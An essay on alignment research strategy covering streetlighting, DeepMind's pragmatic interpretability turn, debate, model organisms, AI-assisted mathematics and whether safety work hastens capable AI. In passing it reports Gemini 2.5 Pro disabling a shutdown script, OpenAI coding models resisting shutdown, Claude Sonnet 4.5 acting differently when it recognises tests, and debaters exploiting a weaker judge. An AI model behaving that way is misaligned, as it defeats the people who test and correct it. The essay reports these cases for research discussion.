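The title of an October 2026 paper states the result of its experiment comparing kinds of judge: *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The paper also describes earlier attempts to train models through debate. In one, training with a weaker model as judge raised accuracy on mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

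Kidd was right that the objections to debate were not proofs, and the researchers who stayed with it now know a good deal more about when it helps. But their findings are also awkward for his side, because debate seems to need a judge who can check the debaters' claims, and the reason for using debate is that people may be unable to check the work of a much more capable AI.

### The people who said it wasn't real intelligence

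Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI on interpretability (the attempt to work out what goes on inside a trained model), conceded more to Wentworth than Kwa or Kidd did. He was sympathetic to the view that most prosaic work is streetlighting, but he argued from the history of language models that the whole field had not gone astray.

Gao wrote that for years many specialists in language and vision said neural networks learned syntax without meaning, or had no model of the world. They concluded that building bigger networks brought nobody closer to real intelligence. They were right that early networks were shallow and often failed at basic reasoning, but they treated an incomplete success as no progress at all. In Gao's view, the approaches that aimed at intelligence more directly have done no better. He added that at least 90 percent of the papers at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference,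 are useless for building general AI, yet the field has still advanced alarmingly fast.

Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the bad work is also the most popular. Gao replied that the same had been true of language models. Many academics disliked GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and hardly anyone noticed when the paper on scaling laws showed how predictably models improve with size.

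Wentworth's more important answer was to ask whether a piece of work is general enough to matter once somebody has solved the rest of the problem, given that much else will have changed by then in ways nobody can predict. This test is better than his earlier one because it doesn't count a promising approach against a problem. The floor of Pólya's box passes, and so do Medawar's tolerant mice, although surgeons never used his method. But applying the test to current research requires a forecast, and Gao's point was that well-informed people had made that forecast badly about GPT-2.

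His analogy has a weakness, though. People who doubted the value of larger models could watch the models improve, and even most sceptics now accept that neural networks were a big step. Alignment researchers may not find out that they are wrong if a model learns to look well behaved.

When Gao offered interpretability as prosaic work that might pass the test, Wentworth largely agreed. He doesn't really count it as prosaic, and he said the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if it had about ten times as much time as there seems to be. This is a considerable concession, since it leaves the deadline as his main objection to a popular line of empirical work. Gao also proposed building small models that show a feared failure, studying why networks generalise, making reward models that hold up under heavy optimisation, and working on methods such as debate for supervising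 AI. Wentworth called all four basically useless for aligning AI significantly smarter than people, at least in any form he had seen. He later exempted one mathematical approach to generalisation, and he allowed that frightening demonstrations might have political value.

Wentworth gave few reasons in that exchange, and another commenter complained about this. The commenter shared his worries but thought that people who held them kept repeating the general objection without connecting it to the details of particular papers. In the commenter's experience, researchers often change direction when someone discusses their work with them. Wentworth answered that he had tried this with AI control, research on using AI safely even if it is misaligned, and expected basically nobody to do anything useful as a result. He thought the people drawn to that work were matching phrases instead of thinking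 about what the phrases meant. If so, arguing over details would be pointless, but a critic who believes this will have trouble finding out if he is wrong.

### Theorists under the streetlight

The charge of streetlighting applies equally to theorists. Kwa suggests that MIRI worked on decision theory, the mathematics of choosing rationally, partly because it could hire people to do it. He thinks the subject should probably not have taken up the roughly 30 percent of researchers' time that it once did. MIRI's researchers had their own reasons for thinking it important, and Kwa's claim is more a suspicion than a finding, but Wentworth's suspicion about Bob is of the same kind. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician whom MIRI has supported and who thinks agent foundations essential, listed among MIRI's faults that it looked for nails instead of hammers, meaning that it looked for problems to fit its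 tools.

Machine learning researchers had a version of this quarrel in 2017. Ali Rahimi, accepting an award at NeurIPS, said that the field had become alchemy because its practitioners used methods they didn't understand. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics and the telescope before the theory of optics. He said that theorists' preference for simple phenomena had once led the field to abandon neural networks for more than ten years in favour of methods that came with proofs. He compared sticking with a method because it is open to theoretical analysis to looking for lost car keys under a street light.

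One of Wentworth's commenters brought up LeCun's reply, and another made a similar argument about alignment, calling agent foundations "a castle in the clouds" that sometimes assumes unlimited computing power, or a clean boundary between an AI's thinking and the outside world. A third pointed out that machine-learning theorists make the same idealisations. The standard proof that neural networks can approximate any function, for example, sets no limit on their size. And agent foundations researchers had spent years studying the problem of the missing boundary, while practitioners mostly assumed the boundary was there. An idealisation is a simplified problem, so Pólya's question of whether researchers can put back what they left out applies to theorists as well.

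### DeepMind's interpretability team changes course

In December 2025 the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would choose problems largely by tractability. The team had been trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* it gave up that goal to work on the most important problems where its members have some advantage over other researchers, a policy close to Medawar's maxim.

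The team was disappointed with the progress of the ambitious work, including its own. More capable models had also made it possible to study new questions experimentally, but existing techniques worked poorly on them. The team's main example of what went wrong is the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would correspond to a concept people could understand. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and measured progress by how accurately the features reproduced the original activity. It improved that score without knowing what a better score would be useful for. When it tried the tools on practical tasks, they mostly failed to make classifiers more reliable on unfamiliar data, though they helped uncover things nobody had thought to look for.

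Complete reverse-engineering is about the hardest goal in interpretability, yet the people pursuing it ended up improving a convenient metric. Wentworth's complaint about gliders and the moon fits them well. An ambitious goal evidently doesn't prevent streetlighting if researchers spend their days on whatever is easiest to measure.

The team's main safeguard is to give each project a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help with AGI, and a "proxy task", something researchers can test on present models. The proxy task is good enough only if success at it would make them believe they had moved towards the North Star. They also look for ways to succeed at the proxy task without making that progress. For example, a lie detector that catches only a model writing "I should lie now" would do well on a test but fail against a careful liar. Researchers may follow their curiosity for a fixed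 period, often two weeks, but must then show that their findings help with some task. They may extend the period, though preferably only once. The team also tries simple methods first.

Nanda (2025), who leads the team, explained the change in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, using an example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had not misbehaved in any of the company's existing alignment tests, apparently because it had become good at recognising tests. When researchers suppressed the internal pattern linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved about 8 percent of the time. They used a simple subtraction, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

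In another case, the DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that the model was confused by having instructions both to finish some mathematics problems and to allow the shutdown. Once they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. The investigation quickly gave a useful answer about one model, though the team notes that Palisade, another research group, found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

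Since the change, the team has published work that would have been hard to predict from its old agenda. Josh Engels, a team member, has written in posts that most of the safety-relevant properties the team studied in Gemini seem to come from supervised fine-tuning, the stage of training on example answers, and that the team has tried filtering those examples.

In its statement, the team answers "Maybe?" to the question of whether it is just giving up. It has given up on complete reverse-engineering but not on making AGI go well. The researcher Richard Ngo commented that large parts of AI safety no longer even aspire to solve misalignment, though he thought this team's work was more principled than most. He doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance what their theories would be good for. A defender answered that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements.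 The team accepts that undirected science may produce the largest breakthroughs and wants some people to keep doing it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it.

Four days after the announcement, Gao (2025) defended the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He expects AGI to look very different from current models, so he wants knowledge that will outlast them, whereas the DeepMind team expects the first dangerous systems to be fairly similar to today's. Because of these different expectations, the two sides also disagree about the result of Wentworth's test.

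Gao also argued that there was a next step to take towards the ambitious goal. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour of a language model using more than two dozen attention heads of 64 channels each, over 1,500 channels in total. His team could now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison isn't quite fair, because his team had trained its models specially to be easy to read. Every existing method still scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding that he knows.

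One reader doubted that the goal of full understanding made sense, because no one could hold every detail of a large model in mind, and a correct answer about one part might depend on something hidden in another. Gao admitted that full understanding might be impossible, but thought the potential benefit was large enough to justify trying. The reader still liked most of the projects and wanted them to continue.

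## When a solvable problem is the right choice

Medawar's advice to choose the most important problem you think you can solve works well in a science that meets four conditions: there must be time to reach the harder problems later, solved problems must contribute to a larger result, researchers must be able to recognise a solution, and solving a problem must do no harm.

Transplantation research met all four conditions. Patients died for lack of grafts, but researchers who failed in 1944 could still try again in 1953. Owen's finding about calves was still true when Medawar needed it. Anyone could see whether a patch of white skin was alive on a brown mouse, and making mice tolerant of grafts didn't endanger the public. Alignment research has difficulty meeting each condition, but that isn't always a reason to work on the hard parts.

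### The deadline

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who warned researchers about streetlighting, somewhat agrees that it is a good way to run a large science that has no settled concepts yet. He even thinks that if every computer disappeared, the alignment field of 2024 would eventually solve the real problems by going from one accessible problem to the next. But he thinks alignment is an exception, because somebody may build AI far more capable than people before this slow method has finished, and because alignment needs ideas about minds that nobody has had yet, for example about how a mind holds its values.

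The deadline helps his case only if it leaves enough time for a direct attack on the hard parts but not for the slower route through accessible problems. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that accessible problems would add up to a solution in 50 years and a direct attack would take 20. If dangerous AI is 30 years away, only the direct attack finishes in time. If it is 5 years away, neither does, and the deadline is no reason to prefer the hard parts. The argument is weaker still for a problem with no first step, since nobody can say whether it needs 20 years or 200. A short deadline might even favour modest work that makes the next few AI systems somewhat safer, if partial safety is worth having.

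Benson-Tilsen seems to accept much of this. *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post, asks what to tell mathematicians who fear that AI will take their jobs. In the comments, he guessed very roughly that three times as much alignment research as was done in the past two decades would not come close to solving the problem. He again recommended work on human intelligence instead, and another commenter suggested also working to prevent anyone from building superhuman AI soon. Neither proposal relies on today's researchers solving alignment in time.

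Many people at AI companies plan instead to make what progress they can and then have AI systems do the research on the hard parts. This is close to waiting for a problem to become soluble. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic supports the plan in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), but he gives several reasons for people to work on the hard parts now. AI will take over alignment research gradually, so people will probably still be doing a lot of it when the hard parts arrive. The AI systems doing the research will themselves need to be aligned, which may require solving some hard parts first. A company in a race may not give these systems enough time at the end. And people who have never worked on the hard parts won't know what to ask the AI for, or how to judge its answers. The last reason is probably the best, because it applies however long the deadline is.

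### A, B and C

Mathematicians can leave a result unused for decades because "once a theorem is proven it stays proven", as the LessWrong writer djbinder says in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). A finding about one language model, however, may not hold for its successor. Even a finding that lasts may be only part of a solution that nobody completes.

*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a short post of advice to alignment researchers, describes an agenda that would solve alignment if three problems, A, B and C, were all solved, but would fail if any one were not. The post warns against working on A merely because it is manageable, when C may be impossible. Working on A is fine if it helps with C or shows how tractable C is.

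How much this matters depends on the chances. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chances of solving A, B and C are independent and equal to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.05. The agenda then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.036. The table shows the effect of one researcher's contribution in this case, and then in a case where either of two routes would be enough. In the second case, the hard route has a 0.05 chance of success and the piecemeal route has a 0.3 chance.

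| What is needed | What the researcher adds | Chance of success | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Nothing | 0.036 | – |
| A, B and C | 0.05 to A | 0.038 | 0.002 |
| A, B and C | 0.01 to C | 0.0432 | 0.0072 |
| A, B and C | 0.001 to C | 0.03672 | 0.00072 |
| Either route | Nothing | 0.335 | – |
| Either route | 0.05 to the piecemeal route | 0.3825 | 0.0475 |
| Either route | 0.01 to the hard route | 0.342 | 0.007 |

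When the agenda needs all three, a rise in C is multiplied by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and a rise in A by only 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so progress on C is worth 18 times as much as equal progress on A. A researcher who could add 0.05 to A should still choose C if she can add more than about 0.0028 to it. This is a good argument for Wentworth's position, but only for people who can move C at all. Alice, who spent months on ELK and got nowhere, may have been adding 0.001 or nothing, in which case A is the better choice even though C is the bottleneck.

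When either route is enough, the chance of success is one minus the chance that both fail, or 1 − 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.335. A researcher on the hard route would have to add about 0.068 to that route's chance, more than doubling it, to match the researcher who adds 0.05 to the piecemeal route. So the choice depends on whether the hard part is necessary and on what a particular researcher can contribute.

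A commenter on the post gave an example in which the hard part didn't need solving. A company runs an app for booking childcare and wants its calendar to be always correct and always available, even when part of the network is down. Computer scientists have proved that no system can guarantee both. But serious network failures are rare, and for most purposes a calendar that is occasionally out of date is good enough. The company would do better to put its effort into recruiting daycares and checking their licences. The commenter thought that work on A and B in alignment would likewise keep some value if C failed, since it might strengthen a partial solution to C or combine with something else.

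The post's author replied that a business can make a little more or a little less money, whereas an AI that people have 90 percent figured out how to align will still kill them. The commenter thought this was an open question and suggested that the disagreement might depend on whether a single self-improving AI will take control of everything. That seems right. If one system gets one chance to seize power, the calculations in the upper half of the table apply. If many systems of limited ability check one another, partial solutions are worth much more. Soares's sharp left turn is a reason to expect the first situation, so people who doubt it should be more willing to work on alignment piecemeal.

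Another argument for starting with C concerns only the order of work. Say A and C take two years each, and a team needs both and stops as soon as one fails. If it starts with A, it will spend 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8 years on average. If it starts with C, it will spend 2 + 0.05 × 2 = 2.1 years. The chance of success is the same either way, so starting with C frees an average of 1.7 years for other work. But the team only saves this time if it can tell after two years that C has failed. Attempts at the hard parts of alignment rarely fail so clearly, and a researcher who can't tell that an approach has failed may stay with it for a decade.

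### Knowing when a problem is solved

Theorists do get some feedback. They can check proofs and look for cases where a proposal fails, such as the photograph in front of the camera, which defeats the plan of training an AI on what the camera shows. Benson-Tilsen adds that if a researcher can argue that any solution must deal with a certain difficulty, they can discard every proposal that ignores it. He also relies on introspection, because he thinks human minds are the only ones available to study so far. These checks are much better at exposing bad ideas than at confirming good ones. For example, even a correct proof can't show that its definitions fit an AI nobody has built.

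Experimenters have better feedback, at least for now. Hubinger points out in his essay that people can still read a record of what a model did and judge whether it misbehaved. Once AI does things too complicated for people to follow, people will have no correct answers to check against. He thinks the failures found so far have been the easy version of the problem, because the models misbehaved openly and often wrote down their bad reasons.

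One of his remedies is the "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a particular fault. Because they know what the fault is, they can test whether a method finds or removes it. Medawar's inbred mice gave him a similar advantage, because he knew what normally happened to a graft. But a fault that researchers know how to plant may be easier to find than one that develops by itself.

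The question of how far to trust work without practical tests came up again in August 2026, in the comments on Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's team on scalable oversight (the supervision of AI whose work people can't check directly), argued that practical applications show which insights are real, and that Ngo overrates anyone's ability to recognise progress by argument alone. Ngo answered that asking only whether a method works yields very little information. He gave the example of Darwin staring at birds and beetles that other people would have found mundane. DeepMind's experience with sparse autoencoders favours Marks, since their weaknesses showed up on practical tasks, but Darwin's work on beetles would have failed most tests of usefulness.

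### What changed in mathematics in 2026

Mathematicians can recognise a solution better than almost anyone, but the set of problems they could solve changed quickly in 2026. By early December, according to djbinder, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in a few months. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. A mathematician who dismissed the problem in January as beyond her would have been applying Medawar's rule sensibly, but her judgement would have been out of date before the end of the year.

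Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe the largest single batch of results. On 6 October OpenAI released full or partial answers to 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given a model. An average result took about three hours of computing, at a cost they estimate very roughly as $100 to $1,000. For 42 percent of the results, the release included a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. One paper, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of its theorem takes nine lines, so a reader who understands those lines can leave the checking to the computer.

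A precisely stated problem can still be hard, and the model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems. But a machine can make thousands of attempts at such a problem and check which ones succeed. If researchers could state the hard parts of alignment as precisely, some of those parts might become soluble very quickly.

Stating a problem is work too, even in mathematics. Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. When Erdős had stated a problem ambiguously, Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of it, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis (2026) describes a theorem he considers his second-best result. It is "shockingly easy to prove" and needs only a few pages once the preliminaries are right, so the achievement was evidently finding the preliminaries.

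Alignment has more of this work left to do. One commenter on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom* thought that many of alignment's open problems were either ill-defined or too hard, and gave the example of counterlogicals. Suppose a program is choosing between two actions, and it follows from the program's code that it will choose the first. To compare them, it has to work out what would happen if it chose the second, which is logically impossible. In ordinary logic everything follows from an impossibility, so the question has no useful answer. Deciding what properties a better kind of answer should have is philosophy, and it has to be done before anyone can prove a theorem about one. Benson-Tilsen was more pessimistic and doubted that it was feasible to direct people to the parts of alignment that matter.

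*Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on a public collection of open problems, and Mario Brčić maintains a companion atlas of machine-checked proofs, with verdicts on submitted solutions. The collection's founder says that Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of its problems, so AI models are already formulating some of them too. Someone still has to judge whether a problem remains relevant to real AI once it is precise enough to state in Lean. The pace of progress in 2026 is a reason for researchers to spend less time proving things and more time on that judgement. It is much weaker evidence that the hard parts of alignment are about to become solvable.

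### When a solution does harm

Medawar's success in getting mice to keep their grafts left nobody worse off, but Ngo, who worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers helped the leading AI companies towards AGI by solving useful problems. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano and others developed it as a first step towards supervising AI more capable than people, but it also made language models much more pleasant to use. OpenAI found that its raters preferred a model trained this way to one that had more than 100 times as many parameters but had learned only from example answers.

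Ngo tells a similar story about WebGPT, an OpenAI model that could browse the internet. Its developers could defend it as alignment research because a model that looks things up might be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of it, and someone on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's launch drew many billions of dollars into AI. RLHF was a fine choice by Medawar's rule, because its developers chose an important problem they thought they could solve, and they solved it. Ngo objects that people who set out to put safety ahead achieved something close to the opposite, and that they kept finding arguments for whatever they already wanted to build. He doesn't claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world.

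Christiano has replied that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on good example dialogues. The raters' preference is evidence against this, but another researcher, Beth Barnes, has cautioned that the model they preferred was trained on their own preferences.

Marks said he took the criticism personally, because he would have made Christiano's choices and is following a similar policy now. He agreed that he should change that policy if those choices had made things worse. But he thought Ngo had counted the harms and assumed that the benefits were close to nothing. Today's AI systems write out much of their reasoning in words people can read, and they mostly don't do the damage they could. Marks thinks alignment research deserves some of the credit. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but he put most of them down to luck and doubted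 that anyone can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. If no one can, then no one can show that the research did net harm either. That is consistent with what Ngo claims, but it gives Marks little reason to change jobs.

Marks also argued that almost any progress in alignment, including progress on the deep problems, makes AI more commercially valuable. A real theory of intelligence could speed up AI more than RLHF did, and MIRI at one time kept its research private by default because of that danger. So the risk of helping to build more capable AI is a reason for caution about working on both easy and hard problems.

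Wei Dai distinguishes between two kinds of safety problem. Some are visible to company leaders and governments, who are unlikely to allow an AI's release until somebody solves them. Others are so obscure or hard to understand that leaders will release the AI regardless. Suppose an AI has one problem of each kind. If researchers solve the visible one in 2027 instead of 2029, the company releases the AI two years sooner, which leaves two years less to discover the hidden one before release. Visible problems also tend to be the ones that researchers can make progress on, so Medawar's rule would often recommend them.

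In the discussion with Marks, Raemon used Dai's argument to suggest that commercially useful safety work is probably worse than useless. Another commenter pointed out that a problem may be obvious enough for a company to spend money on without being obvious enough for the whole world to stop until somebody solves it. If the company would release the AI anyway, solving the visible problem makes the AI safer without bringing its release forward. Dai also considers a defence he attributes to Christiano, that researchers sometimes have to solve a visible problem before they can attack a hidden one. Marks similarly argued that without studying RLHF first, nobody could tell whether debate worked because of the arguments or simply because people had labelled the answers.

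Dai concluded that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Researchers can sometimes expose a problem they don't know how to solve by building a small model in which the failure plainly occurs. Hubinger wants model organisms partly because they could convince the rest of the world that the hard problems are real.
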